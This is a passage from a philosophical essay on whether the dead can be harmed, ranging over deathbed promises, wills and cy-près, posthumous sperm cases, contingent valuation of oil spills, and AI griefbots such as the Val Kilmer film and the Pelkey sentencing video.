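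He still wants doctors to record people's wishes and to intend to follow them unless there is a good reason not to. Olick wonders whether, under this policy, a refusal could ever outweigh saving a life. If only the living matter, it is also unclear why doctors should follow through on that intention after the patient has died.

One answer is that the living benefit from practices that protect the dead. Dees finds this kind of explanation in Partridge, Taylor and Joan Callahan. People care about what will happen to their families after they die, so they create institutions such as wills, and everyone has an interest in keeping those institutions reliable.

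Dees objects that this leaves out some cases. Suppose Antonio has always told his family that he wants his body buried intact, but when he dies his wife lets doctors take his organs. Ignoring refusals like his might make people trust hospitals less. But suppose Tyrone, who had been unenthusiastic about having children, dies in a car accident at 27, and his mother has doctors retrieve his sperm so that she can have a grandchild. Hardly anyone has expectations about such retrievals, so it is hard to say which practice she undermines.

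Dees also argues that if the dead have no interests, we should teach people to stop trying to control the future rather than help them do it. This seems less convincing. Nobel could want to support science after his death without believing that it would benefit him, so he needn't have been mistaken.

The remaining objection is that these explanations are too indirect. A widow who keeps a promise to her husband thinks she owes it to him, not that she is preserving an institution. Partridge answered that a person's motive for keeping a rule can differ from what justifies the rule. That is true of many rules, but it leaves open what someone should do when breaking the rule would affect nobody.

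### A secret deathbed promise

Suppose Alice asked Ted for his promise on her deathbed, with nobody else in the room. He meant it, so he didn't deceive her. But after her death his knees hurt, so he scattered her ashes respectfully in the garden instead. He told nobody and died a week later, so the broken promise had little time to affect his character or anyone who might have relied on him.

If duties to the dead depend only on effects on the living, Ted has done nothing wrong. Smart (1956) discusses a similar case, a secret promise on a desert island, in connection with the argument that we shouldn't do something because it would be bad if everyone did it. On one reading, the argument is that our act will cause other people to do the same. A secret act doesn't have this effect, so the argument doesn't apply to it. On the other reading, the argument is that it would be bad if everyone acted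 this way, whether or not our own act encourages them. Partridge can condemn Ted on the second reading, since nobody would want a rule that let survivors break their promises whenever they could do so in secret.

The table compares the garden with the original story, assuming that nobody ever finds out in either case.

| Account | Ted flushes the ashes | Ted scatters them in the garden |
|---|---|---|
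| Frustrated desire | He harms Alice | He harms Alice |
| Degradation (Levenbook) | He harms Alice | He does no harm |
| Rights that outlive their holder | He wrongs Alice | He wrongs Alice |
| Posthumous dignity (De Baets) | He fails in his duty but does no harm | The same, if her wish was reasonable |
| Rules that everyone has reason to want (Partridge) | He breaks a justified rule | He breaks a justified rule |
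| Effects on the living | He does nothing wrong | He does nothing wrong |
| No harms or wrongs to the dead (Taylor) | He thwarts her interest but doesn't wrong her | The same |

Other explanations focus on Ted. *Contextual Exceptionalism After Death* raises the possibility that breaking a deathbed promise is wrong merely because it violates the virtue of respecting others. Ted would then have acted badly in both versions, but worse in the first, because flushing the ashes expresses contempt as well as unreliability.

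Many people will feel that Ted did something wrong in the garden. This counts against the view that only effects matter, but perhaps not by much. Partridge warned that it is difficult to imagine a libel that has no effect on its victim, especially since we know about the libel as we read the story. The same difficulty applies to Ted's secret. People who have learned to keep promises will also tend to react badly to a broken one, even when it does no harm, and a society would probably want them to react this way.

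The accounts disagree most in practice when keeping the promise is a burden. If the climb would have endangered Ted's heart, most people would excuse him, and Alice would probably have released him if he could have asked her. Someone who believes he owed Alice the climb would ask whether sore knees were also a good enough excuse, but if only the effects on the living matter, he didn't need an excuse.

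## How do law and public policy treat wishes whose fulfilment is never seen?

Alice had only Ted's promise, so whether sore knees excused him was a matter for his conscience. People who want more than a promise can write a will, set up a charity, or sign a form about their organs, and courts and hospitals may then act on the wish after they die. Governments also give weight to living people's wishes about places they will never visit, for example when calculating how much an oil company should pay for a spill. These practices could be set up without settling whether fulfilling such wishes benefits the people who have them, but some of the rules fit one philosophical account better than another.

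### Wills and their limits

A will names an executor, who pays the dead person's debts and distributes what is left. Executors have to follow the will, and the people who inherit under it can sue them if they don't. When a will is unclear, judges look for what its author intended. In *Sheltering Arms Hospital of Richmond, Virginia v. Shineberger* (1941), the Arkansas Supreme Court called following that intention the paramount principle for reading wills, as long as it doesn't conflict with public policy or a rule of law.

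The Missouri Court of Appeals held in *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust Co* (1975) that Louise Woodruff Johnston's will conflicted with public policy. She died in 1973, leaving instructions for her executor to demolish her house in St. Louis, sell the land and add the money to the rest of her estate. The house and land were worth $40,000. The empty lot would fetch at most $5,000 and demolition would cost $4,350, leaving at most $650. Her neighbours sued to save the house and lost, but won on appeal by two votes to one. The majority held that the demolition would harm the neighbours, the city and the heirs, and was "without benefit to the dead woman".

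On the simplest desire theory, the majority was wrong to deny that demolishing the house would benefit Mrs Johnston, because it would have given her what she wanted, whatever her reasons. They could instead have said that the losses to living people outweighed any benefit to her. Judge Clemens dissented because nobody knew why she wanted the house demolished, so the majority had no basis for calling the instruction capricious. She could have demolished it while she was alive, and he saw nothing to prevent her from ordering her executor to do it later.

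The majority replied that living owners usually avoid waste because they want to enjoy their property, whereas only the courts can restrain the dead. They cited an 1882 English case in which a judge refused to let trustees seal up a house for twenty years, as its owner's will required. In 1915, Scottish judges struck down Miss M'Caig's plan for eleven statues honouring her family in a tower that the public could never enter. They called the plan an absurd whim, though she evidently cared about it. A stated reason can help. In a decision published by FindLaw, a New York court contrasted Mrs Johnston's unexplained instruction with the will of Anna Beck, whose motive it found compelling. It also cited an Ohio case in which a court allowed a direction to destroy a house.

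Other rules limit how long the dead can control property. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a gift is void unless it is certain to take effect, if it ever does, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when it was made. So Alice could not leave a farm to the first of her descendants to climb Everest, because that might take centuries. Many American states have relaxed or abolished the rule. Where it survives, it gives the living some protection from having their wishes overridden by those of the dead, without anyone having to measure preferences.

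Charitable trusts can last forever, so some founders' instructions eventually stop making sense. Judges can then apply a doctrine called cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". The Maine Legislature's *§413. Cy pres* lets a court redirect a trust's property in a way consistent with the founder's charitable purposes when the trust's purpose becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful. The property doesn't go back to the founder's heirs. The West Virginia Legislature's *§44D-4-413. Cy pres* gives judges less freedom, because they must fulfil the founder's intention as nearly as possible.

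Judges who considered only the needs of living people would redirect a charitable gift whenever another charity could do more good with it. Cy-près requires more than that, so it gives founders' wishes some weight. But Partridge could explain this too, by basing duties to the dead on rules that everyone has reason to want, since people might give less to charity if courts redirected gifts so freely.

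Dees describes a change of terms that is harder to justify by appealing to what the founder wanted. William Marsh Rice left money for an institute in Houston that would teach only white people and charge no fees. The trustees of what became Rice University eventually dropped both conditions. Dees thinks they were right to put Rice's broader aim of creating an excellent institution first. But Rice may have wanted a white university just as much as a good one. If so, the better justification is that the trustees should not have carried out a racist wish, however much it mattered to him.

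The law of wills probably fits Partridge's account best. Judges enforce a valid will without asking how strongly its author wanted its terms, and the Missouri judges treated the power to leave property as something the state grants and can limit. A desire theorist can still support nearly all the same rules, because a reliable system of wills satisfies many of people's desires about what happens after they die.

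### When relatives object

Decisions about a dead person's body often cause conflict because the relatives have strong wishes of their own. US states have based their organ donation laws on a model law, the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, which lets people agree or refuse to donate their organs after death. The current version generally prevents relatives from overriding an adult's recorded decision either way. So if Antonio, in Dees's example, had signed a refusal, his wife could not lawfully have let doctors take his organs.

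In practice, a refusal to donate organs is often more likely to be honoured than an agreement. In England, doctors rarely take organs if the family objects, even if the dead person had registered as a donor. Dees mentions T. M. Wilkinson's argument that families should be allowed to veto donation because people may already distrust doctors who want organs. If only frustrated desires mattered, ignoring a wish to donate would be as bad as ignoring an equally strong refusal. The different treatment makes more sense if people have a right not to have their bodies used without permission, because doctors who leave a willing donor's organs alone don't violate that right.

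John Harris thinks that not even a refusal should stop doctors from taking organs from the dead, because nobody is entitled to keep their body whole after death if that means other people die. Dees answers that an intact body is central to some people's religion or sense of who they are. Harris would therefore have to show that the organ shortage is an emergency serious enough to override these objections. Even compulsory vaccination programmes, which protect the whole community, usually allow religious exemptions.

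In *Estate of Joseph M. Kievernagel* (2008), the California Court of Appeal considered a conflict between a dead man's recorded wish and what his widow wanted. Joseph and Iris Kievernagel had been married for ten years when he died in a helicopter crash. He had opposed having children but agreed to fertility treatment because she wanted them so much. According to their marriage counsellor, he believed she would divorce him if he refused. The clinic stored some of his sperm as a backup, and its agreement let the couple choose whether the sperm would be given to Iris or discarded if he died. Iris filled in the form, choosing to have it discarded, and Joseph initialled the choice and signed.

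After Joseph died, Iris asked a court to release his sperm so that she could try to have his child. His parents objected because they understood that he didn't want to become a father after his death. Iris argued that he hadn't even read the form. The trial judge found it more likely than not that he had wanted the clinic to discard the sperm, and refused her request. She appealed and lost, because the appeal judges held that the donor's intent must control.

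One of Iris's arguments was close to the existence requirement. She said the right to decide whether to have children rests on a right to privacy that ends at death, so only her right remained to be considered. The judges said Joseph had something like ownership of the decision when he died, but they didn't decide whether the dead have rights. Iris's right would have been at stake only if she could not become pregnant with anyone else's sperm. The judges' reasoning about Joseph resembles Levenbook's suggestion that a right held during life can settle which later acts would violate it.

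Courts also follow the dead man's wishes when they favour his partner. In *Hecht*, an earlier case that the Kievernagel judges relied on, a man had left 15 vials of sperm to his girlfriend. His adult children asked a court to have the sperm destroyed, but appeal judges overturned an order to destroy it. In a French case, Alain Parpalaix had left no instructions, but his widow and parents persuaded a court that he had wanted her to have his child.

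Without evidence of what a dead person wanted, California courts presume that the person didn't want to become a parent after death. The law firm Horvitz & Levy describes a case in which a widow sued a tissue bank that could not find her husband's sperm ten years after his death. She lost because she wasn't legally entitled to use it. Probate Stars explains that a law about transplants didn't help her because conceiving a child isn't a transplant. The account based on frustrated desires explains why the court sided with Joseph, but it doesn't explain this presumption, because a man who never thought about the question had no wish to frustrate. The presumption makes more sense if using someone's sperm requires their permission.

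### Paying to protect places nobody in the household will visit

Wills and consent forms record the wishes of people who have since died, while environmental economists try to measure the wishes of living people, including wishes about things they will never see. They use the terms existence value, non-use value and passive use value for what people would pay to preserve a place they don't use. According to *The True Cost of an Oil Spill*, from the US ocean agency NOAA, people may care about a resource for the sake of future generations or want to know that it exists. Resources' *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* explains that economists generally treat the loss of this value as being as real as a loss to people who use the place to fish or sail.

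The value people place on places they never visit is hard to measure, because they don't buy tickets or drive there. Contingent valuation estimates it by asking people in a survey what they would pay for a specific change. The method is called contingent because the answers depend on the situation the survey describes.

The best-known example followed the *Exxon Valdez* disaster of March 1989, when a tanker hit a reef in Alaska. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey, paid for by the state of Alaska, of what the spill had cost Americans who didn't use the area. In interviews lasting about 40 minutes, people saw maps and photographs and heard how many birds had died. The interviewers also explained that no species was at risk of extinction, and they showed no pictures of oiled birds, to avoid inflating the answers. They then described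 a plan for two Coast Guard ships to escort every tanker for ten years, and asked whether people would vote for it if their household had to pay a one-time tax of a certain amount.

Each person voted on the plan at one of four prices, chosen at random, and then at a higher price if they had said yes or a lower one if they had said no. By comparing the votes at different prices, Carson and colleagues estimated that half of all households would pay about $30 or more. Multiplying $30 by the number of English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion. Some households would pay far more than $30, so later calculations based on the average gave $4.87 billion or $7.19 billion. An estimate of the value of lost recreation trips alone was only about $4 million. Exxon settled with the governments for $1 billion and spent over $2 billion more on its response to the spill and on restoration.

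After BP's Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, a team that included some of the same economists ran a larger survey for the US government. They gave two randomly chosen groups different lists of the damage. One list covered oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The other added dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young turtles.

| | *Exxon Valdez* | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|
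| Oil spilled | 11 million gallons | 134 million gallons |
| People interviewed in person | 1,043 | 3,656 |
| Response rate | 75% | 48% |
| Prices in the main question | $10 to $120 | $15 to $435 |
| Votes in favour, from lowest to highest price | 67% to 34% | Shorter list: 52% to 24%; longer list: 58% to 28% |
| Estimate per household | Median of $30 | Average of at least $136 (shorter list) or $153 (longer list) |
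| Estimated total | $2.8 billion | $17.2 billion |

The $17.2 billion in *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017) is $153 per household multiplied by about 113 million households. Unlike the Alaskan figure, it includes losses to people who use the area. BP settled in 2016 for $20.8 billion, of which $8.8 billion was for damage to natural resources. The details of the negotiations are confidential, so we can't tell how much the survey influenced them.

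### Whether the answers can be trusted

People who want to save a forest should generally be willing to pay more to save half of it than a fifth. Yet groups asked about different amounts of forest often offer similar sums, a problem called scope insensitivity. *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) cites a review in which 27 of 59 studies of non-use value failed a test of scope sensitivity. The same problem could affect Boonin's way of measuring unfelt harms, as we saw with Rosa.

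The review is a chapter in a book funded by BP. Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, points out that the review counts one study as a failure although the study's summary reports a pass. Whitehead worked for the state of Florida in its case against BP, so both sides have a stake. Even so, a few mistakes could not explain 27 failures.

Better surveys seem to help. In Chung's experiment, people watched a nine-minute film or virtual reality tour of the Amazon and then said what they would pay to protect 20% and 50% of it. They offered roughly two-thirds more for the larger area, but because the same people valued both areas, they may have wanted to look consistent. The Deepwater Horizon survey is a stronger test because each group saw only one list. More people voted for the programme with the longer list at every price, though the average amount they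 would pay rose by only $17. It is hard to know how much it should have risen, since there is no obvious price for harm to dolphins in addition to the deaths of birds.

Another objection is that respondents never actually pay. The OECD's discussion of the method quotes the economist Jerry Hausman's conclusion that respondents "invent their answers on the fly". Defenders reply that people have no reason to lie if they believe that the vote might influence a real decision and that everyone would have to pay the tax. For example, someone willing to pay $100 gains nothing by voting against the plan at $65. The Deepwater Horizon researchers therefore sent each household an official government letter stressing that the study mattered for policy.

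A repeat of the Alaska survey two years later gave almost identical results, and only 3 of the 1,043 original respondents had agreed to pay more than 2% of their income. These facts count against the idea that people pick numbers at random, but some people may ignore the price. Whitehead designed a survey to test for this and estimated a 36% chance that a respondent paid no attention to the cost. Correcting for it halved the estimated willingness to pay. This seems a good reason to treat the totals as rough, though Whitehead defends the method. After the Alaska study, the US government set up a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, which judged that such surveys could provide useful information if they followed strict guidelines.

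People might also be paying for a "warm glow", the good feeling of contributing to a worthy cause. If so, the surveys measure how much people value an experience they have now rather than how much they value a distant place. Carson and colleagues found that people who doubted that the escort ships would work were willing to pay much less, and those who expected a worse spill were willing to pay more. People therefore seem to care about the outcome, though they may also get less of a glow from a plan they expect to fail.

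### What kind of value the surveys measure

Economists who define welfare as the satisfaction of preferences count protecting the Alaskan coast as a benefit to households that will never go there. Their view is close to the unrestricted desire theory, which counts even remote desires. A theory limited to desires about one's own life would exclude most non-use value from these households' well-being, though the coast could still be worth protecting for other reasons.

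The votes are consistent with each of these theories. One person may vote for the escort ships because they enjoy thinking about seabirds, another because they want the birds to live, and a third because they think we owe it to future generations. In Heathwood's terms, a vote shows what someone wants in the behavioural sense, which needn't involve any attraction to the outcome. The surveys also don't show whether people want the birds to survive or want to hear that they have. To find out, researchers would have to ask about a spill that nobody would ever discover.

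A government could treat the votes as the public's judgement about what to protect. Using them to set damages is harder without some view about well-being, because damages are supposed to compensate people for a loss. A hedonist could accept compensating people who were distressed to hear about the spill. Only someone who thinks that unfelt losses count could justify compensating people who cared about the coast but never heard about the spill.

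These surveys do not include the preferences of the dead, however much those people loved a place. Someone who wanted to protect a forest after their death could have left money for it in a will or a charitable trust, but only if they had money to leave.

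## Can an AI imitation of a dead person harm that person?

Many people leave behind thousands of messages, photographs and recordings, known as their digital remains. Survivors can now use them to make a griefbot, which is a chatbot or avatar that talks or looks like the dead person. Suppose Ted feels guilty about the ashes, makes a griefbot from Alice's old messages and confesses to it. It replies in her style, with her usual spelling mistakes, that he is forgiven.

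Alice never forgave Ted, because she never knew there was anything to forgive. Nobody else sees the reply, and she never told him not to make a griefbot, so it is less clear than in the case of the ashes whether Ted has done anything bad for her.

### How a griefbot works

Most recent griefbots run on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. Ted can make such a model imitate Alice in two main ways. The simpler way is to write a prompt, a set of instructions sent to the model with whatever he types. The prompt might describe her character, list the main events of her life and include fifty of her messages as samples. The other way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a large collection of her messages until its replies follow her habits. Another program can copy her voice from recordings and read the replies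 aloud, and video software can animate her photograph.

Many mourners use a general-purpose chatbot to imitate the person they lost. Of the 26 griefbot users in China whom Li and Lan interviewed for *Remember You* (2026), 17 used one called Doubao. One woman wrote out a timeline of how she and her boyfriend had met and fallen in love. A man typed in phrases his dead friend used to say. When replies sounded wrong, users corrected them; one woman objected that her father had never talked to her that way.

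The imitation can preserve what Alice left a record of, such as her jokes, her nickname for Ted and the date of their wedding. But if Ted asks what she felt on the night her mother died, and she never wrote about it, the model will probably still answer, drawing on what people in general write about such nights. Because her style is fairly easy to copy, the invented answer may sound as much like her as a true one. Her messages to Ted also show only how she talked to him, so her sister might not recognise her in the imitation.

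Some systems do not invent anything. Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, describe a chatbot that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made of his father, Fred, which answers questions only with exact quotations from letters and other papers that Fred left. By contrast, the engineer Eugenia Kuyda made a bot of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident, by training a neural network on his text messages. Morris and Brubaker use the term "generative ghost" only for systems that can produce new material, such as opinions about events after the person's death.

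This distinction matters because someone could welcome one kind and hate the other. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, give the example of a person who wouldn't mind their family reading their diary but would object to an AI using it to write new statements in their name. Quotations can also mislead, for example if something Fred wrote about one quarrel is used to answer a question about another.

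Morris and Brubaker also ask who made the imitation and when. People can make one of themselves, as HereAfter's customers do when the company's app interviews them about their lives, or someone else can make it, with or without their permission. People who try out their own imitation while alive can correct it, but after they die only others can judge whether it resembles them.

If Alice had made a griefbot for Ted to use, then on the simplest desire theory she would benefit when he used it. If she had asked him never to make one, the same theory implies that he would harm her by doing so. Most people who have died never considered whether they wanted a griefbot, so their actual wishes often won't determine whether one harms them.

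A more radical possibility is that the griefbot is in some sense Alice. Gan (2026), in *Digital survival with griefbots*, notes that this conflicts with popular philosophical theories of survival, and proposes a theory on which survival comes in degrees. Even if something of Alice survived in the griefbot, it would not be a subject that Ted could harm after her death unless it could fare well or badly. The same difficulty arises for the proposal that people survive as abstract objects.

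### Val Kilmer's last role

The actor Val Kilmer took the part of a Catholic priest in the film *As Deep as the Grave* about five years before he died in 2025, but he was too ill to film any scenes. The director, Coerte Voorhees, first finished a version without the character. According to eWeek's *AI Brings Val Kilmer Back for One Final Performance in New Drama*, Voorhees felt the gap was a glaring problem and approached Kilmer's daughter Mercedes about using AI.

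The filmmakers then recreated Kilmer from archive footage, voice recordings and family material. Sempere (2026) reported in *As deep as the grave* that Kilmer appears for nearly an hour of the three-hour film. *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (ABC News, 2026) reports that his estate approved the project, supplied material and was paid, and that the film's release is planned for 2027.

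Voorhees defended the decision by saying "this is what Val wanted". He says the family told him that Kilmer had thought the story important and wanted his name on it. These reports come from people with a stake in the film, though Kilmer's decision to take the part supports them. Kilmer had also used AI himself, working with the company Sonantic to recreate his voice after throat cancer damaged it. In remarks quoted in Mediaite's *Val Kilmer to Be Resurrected with AI for New Film Role*, he said he was grateful to be able to tell his story "in a voice that feels authentic and familiar".

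*Does AI-Resurrection Harm the Dead?* (Burkett, 2026) applies theories of well-being to the Kilmer film. Hedonism implies that the film can't harm Kilmer if he no longer exists. On a desire theory, using an actor's likeness harms the actor if it violates desires the actor had while alive, but Kilmer seems to have wanted to be in this film. Burkett concludes that this does not clearly settle the question, because it is unclear which desires count.

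The answer also depends on exactly what Kilmer wanted. He might have wanted to play the priest himself, to have his name on the film, or to appear in it by any means available. The reports support the first two. The third is inferred from his attitude to AI, and recreating his own voice while he could approve the result is different from having others create a performance for him after his death.

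Suppose, using made-up numbers, that he wanted to play the part himself with a strength of 6 and to have his name on the film with a strength of 4. His death frustrated the first wish whatever the filmmakers did. Leaving him out would have frustrated the second, and the AI version satisfies it, so he goes from −4 to 4, a gain of 8. But if he also wanted, with a strength of 10, that nobody else create a performance in his name, the AI version takes him from 10 to −10 on that wish, a loss of 20, and he is worse off by 12 overall. Nobody has reported that he had such a wish, and his work with Sonantic makes it less likely, but many actors probably have one.

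We could also say that his wish to be in the film was conditional on his being able to act in it. In that case, his death cancelled the wish, and the AI performance neither satisfies nor frustrates it.

Burkett also considers concurrentism, on which the AI performance can't harm Kilmer, and concludes that critics would then have to object to it on other grounds. The view is just as much a problem for Voorhees if he means that the film is good for Kilmer, because it also rules out benefits after death. But Voorhees could mean only that Kilmer would have given permission. Permission can make it acceptable to use someone's likeness even if it doesn't benefit them, just as signed consent can make it acceptable to use their organs.

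### Words for Christopher Pelkey

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed 37-year-old Christopher Pelkey during a road rage confrontation in Arizona. At the sentencing hearing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played an AI video of her brother addressing the court. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the video opened with a statement that this was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI, and the figure later told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

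The judge said that he loved the video and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" seemed genuine. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, the longest term available. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

Wales wrote every word of the script. O'Grady (2026), in *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*, reports that Wales left out anything she wasn't absolutely sure her brother would have said. She said this was why she did not have the figure forgive Horcasitas or ask for a particular sentence. Strictly speaking, stating a belief in forgiveness is not forgiving someone, but the judge heard it as forgiveness, and so did the family's own lawyer, who called it "a message of forgiveness" in OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025).

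The sister's aims also differed from the message. She wanted the longest possible sentence, and she told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she meant to sway the judge. Understandably, she also wanted the judge to see her brother as a person and not only as the body in the autopsy photographs. If Pelkey would have wanted mercy for Horcasitas, his own likeness may have helped to bring about a harsher sentence. The video may have served his wishes if he would have wanted a long sentence, but it may still have given a misleading impression of his feelings. The reports of the case do not indicate which he would have preferred.

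On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother Pelkey and the video agreed with something he had written, which another brother read out in court. The judges called the video a depiction of Pelkey's thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". They held that it "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes and what the victim thought, and that no disclaimer could fix this.

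Their concern was whether Horcasitas had received a fair sentencing, so the ruling doesn't settle whether anyone harmed or wronged Pelkey. But the idea of interpretive distance helps with that question too. Wales says she is prepared to read the same words aloud at the new hearing. If she does and is wrong about her brother, listeners can attribute the mistake to her, whereas in the video it would have looked like a fact about him.

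Kathleen Coleman, a classicist at Harvard, objected at a public discussion with Wales that "nobody is ever completely predictable", however sure a relative may be. This is a good reason not to present a guess as someone's own words, but it doesn't show that a wrong guess makes the dead person's life go worse. To show that, we would need to identify a wish of Pelkey's that the video frustrated, or give some other account of harm.

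Perhaps he wanted people to know him as he was, in which case accuracy matters. Perhaps, like most people, he had never thought about whether others might speak in his name. In that case, the video frustrated none of his wishes, if we count only those he had actively formed. The modified account of dishonour counts a misrepresentation as harmful if the person would have minded it, so we have to ask how he would have reacted to the video. Wales knew him far better than the judges did, but she also had a motive to believe he would approve.

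| Account | Kilmer's AI performance | Pelkey's AI statement |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No benefit or harm | No benefit or harm |
| Simplest desire theory | Probably a benefit, unless he objected to a substitute | Depends on wishes that nobody has reported |
| Concurrentism | No benefit or harm | No benefit or harm |
| Dishonour that the person would have minded | Probably no harm | Harm if he would have rejected the words |
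| Rights that outlive their holder | No wrong if he would have agreed and that counts as permission | A wrong if only he could authorise words in his name |
| Effects on the living | Depends on audiences, other actors and his family | Unfair to Horcasitas, but some comfort to the family |

In both cases people wrote the words, and AI supplied the face and voice. The film is less troubling because audiences know that the priest's opinions belong to the character, not to Kilmer. The courtroom video was presented as showing what Pelkey himself thought, so it is closer to the false portrait of Salieri in *Amadeus*, though it was meant kindly. A griefbot also speaks as the dead person, but often nobody checks its sentences before a mourner reads them.

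### Memories that nobody can check

Li and Lan, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, studied what long conversations with griefbots do to people's memories of the dead. They recruited 26 participants, aged 17 to 40, through social media sites where people discuss digital mourning, and accepted only those who had used a griefbot for at least a month. Most had recreated a parent or grandparent, and some had been talking to the griefbot for two years. Li and Lan interviewed each participant for 40 minutes to an hour and then sorted the answers into themes.

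Participants shaped the dead person's character from the start. A 29-year-old woman told a simulation of her grandmother about happy memories, illnesses and youthful regrets, but left out what she considered shameful to the family. Another woman admitted that she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she didn't want him to be like that. One man explained away the software's memory lapses by reasoning that his uncle had been old and would naturally forget things.

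Repetition then strengthened users' memories of whatever they had entered. A 19-year-old said her vague memories of her grandmother had become deeper through the chats. This may be a benefit, but a griefbot can only produce what somebody has entered or what the model makes up, and details the user left out are likely to fade by comparison.

The woman who had kept back the family's shame showed the griefbot an old photograph. The reply described how windy that day had been and how she had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. She couldn't remember this, and her grandmother, the person most likely to know, was dead. The woman asked the interviewers whether she had forgotten it, "or did the agent invent it?"

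SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) connects this case with *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion*, which the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward published in *Philosophy & Technology* in November 2026. Ward calls the problem "mnemonic distortion" ("mnemonic" comes from the Greek word for memory). Ward refers to conversational AI agents that simulate interactions with people who have died as "Interactive Personality Constructs of the Dead" instead of "griefbots".

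People have always misremembered the dead, usually in their favour. A griefbot seems different because it can invent whole events, including details such as the weather and clothing, and because it presents them in the voice of someone who was there. If a cousin had told the story about the scarf, the woman could have asked how the cousin knew.

The interviews show that a griefbot can leave someone unsure of her own past, but not how often this happens or how long the uncertainty lasts. Li and Lan had no record of what participants remembered before they started using griefbots, and no comparison group of mourners without them. They acknowledge that people recruited online may be unusually open to new technology, and anyone who disliked griefbots and gave up within a month would have been excluded.

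Whether such distortion is bad for the dead depends on what they cared about. The stern father may have wanted his daughter to think well of him and also to remember the man he really was. These wishes usually go together, and we have treated them as a single wish for a good name after death, but a griefbot can help with the first while working against the second. If she comes to love a gentler man who never existed, the father is no longer remembered as he was, which he might have valued more than her good opinion.

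Boonin's scale measures an unfelt harm by what the person would have given up to avoid it. On this scale, most distortions are probably minor. The grandmother would probably have given up nothing to prevent a false story about a scarf, and might have been glad that it comforted her granddaughter. Other inventions would matter much more, such as a griefbot telling a son that his mother never loved his father, or that she had lost the faith she lived by. If he believed it, the damage to something she cared about would be as great as if a neighbour had lied to him.

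### Comfort and harm for the living

Some objections to griefbots concern harm to the living rather than the dead. When fans made an AI avatar of the Chinese singer Qiao Renliang, his parents were outraged and said it "exposed scars". According to Spitale and Germani, the fans had not asked for the parents' consent. The avatar was plainly bad for the parents, whether or not it was bad for the singer.

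The main worries for users are dependence and interference with grief. *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’* describes grief as a long process in which people are torn between acknowledging a loss and denying it, and argues that software that influences their feelings during this time can damage their well-being. Spitale and Germani discuss the fear that people will find it hard to stop using deathbots and get stuck in mourning. They also report Nora Lindemann's proposal to treat griefbots like experimental therapies, whose makers should show that they are safe and effective before they are widely used. A company that charges for access may also have little reason to help its customers stop.

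People who use griefbots often describe them differently. Most of Li and Lan's participants reported emotional relief. The woman with the scarf compared hers to a crutch that could support her for a moment. Others valued being able to talk without wearing out their friends. One grieving woman's friend had told her that what was done was done. Participants were also widely aware that they might rely on the software too much, and its mistakes reminded them that it was software.

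Kuyda defended the bot of her friend by saying, "it's not about pretending someone's alive. It's about accepting it." This fits with research on "continuing bonds", the ties people keep with the dead. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* reports that such ties can help people adjust to a loss. Impersonating the dead isn't new. Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression* (2025) mentions a ritual the Confucian philosopher Xunzi described in the third century BCE, in which someone played the dead person so that loved ones could engage with them again.

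Metzger reports in *Artificial resurrection* (2026) that researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder who let people try griefbots had expected the bots to feel creepy. Hulick (2026), in *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners*, describes a small study suggesting that emotional fit may do more than accuracy to make a griefbot feel real. If that is right, imperfect records needn't spoil the comfort, which is good for mourners in the short run. But users may also be content with a griefbot that gets the person wrong, so their comfort gives little protection against misrepresenting the dead.

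Designers could reduce this risk by limiting griefbots to the person's recorded words, as Kurzweil did with his father's, and Spitale and Germani mention this as a possible safeguard. But the limit would make griefbots less helpful to people like the young woman in Li and Lan's study who felt guilty because she had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She talked to the griefbot about it and felt that her grandmother was forgiving her, though she knew it wasn't real. Recorded words could not have given her that answer, since her grandmother may never have known there was anything to forgive.

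## Who decides what happens to a dead person's data and likeness?

Ted didn't know whether Alice would have minded a griefbot, and many survivors are in the same position. In a 2012 survey of 2,046 people in the UK, only 20% had thought about what should happen to their social media profiles after they died. When people leave no instructions, a default rule has to determine what others may do with their messages, photographs and voices.

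### What people say they want

In August 2023, 222 American adults took part in an online experiment about a woman called Catherine, who dies in a car accident in her twenties. Her friends are considering a service that would use her texts, recordings and pictures to recreate her as a "virtual android", but they don't know what she would have thought of it. Participants rated how socially acceptable this would be on a five-point scale, then rated it again assuming her parents had agreed. Finally, they were randomly told either that Catherine had agreed to it while she was alive or that she had refused, and they rated it a third time.

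| What participants knew | Acceptable | Neutral | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Catherine's wishes | 11% | 12% | 77% |
| Her parents agreed | 27% | 16% | 57% |
| She had agreed | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| She had refused | 3% | 8% | 89% |

Catherine's own agreement made about three times as much difference as her parents'. But a quarter of those who learned that she had agreed still objected, while almost nobody accepted the plan once she had refused. So people seem to treat a refusal, but not an agreement, as nearly decisive. They treated silence much more like a refusal than consent.

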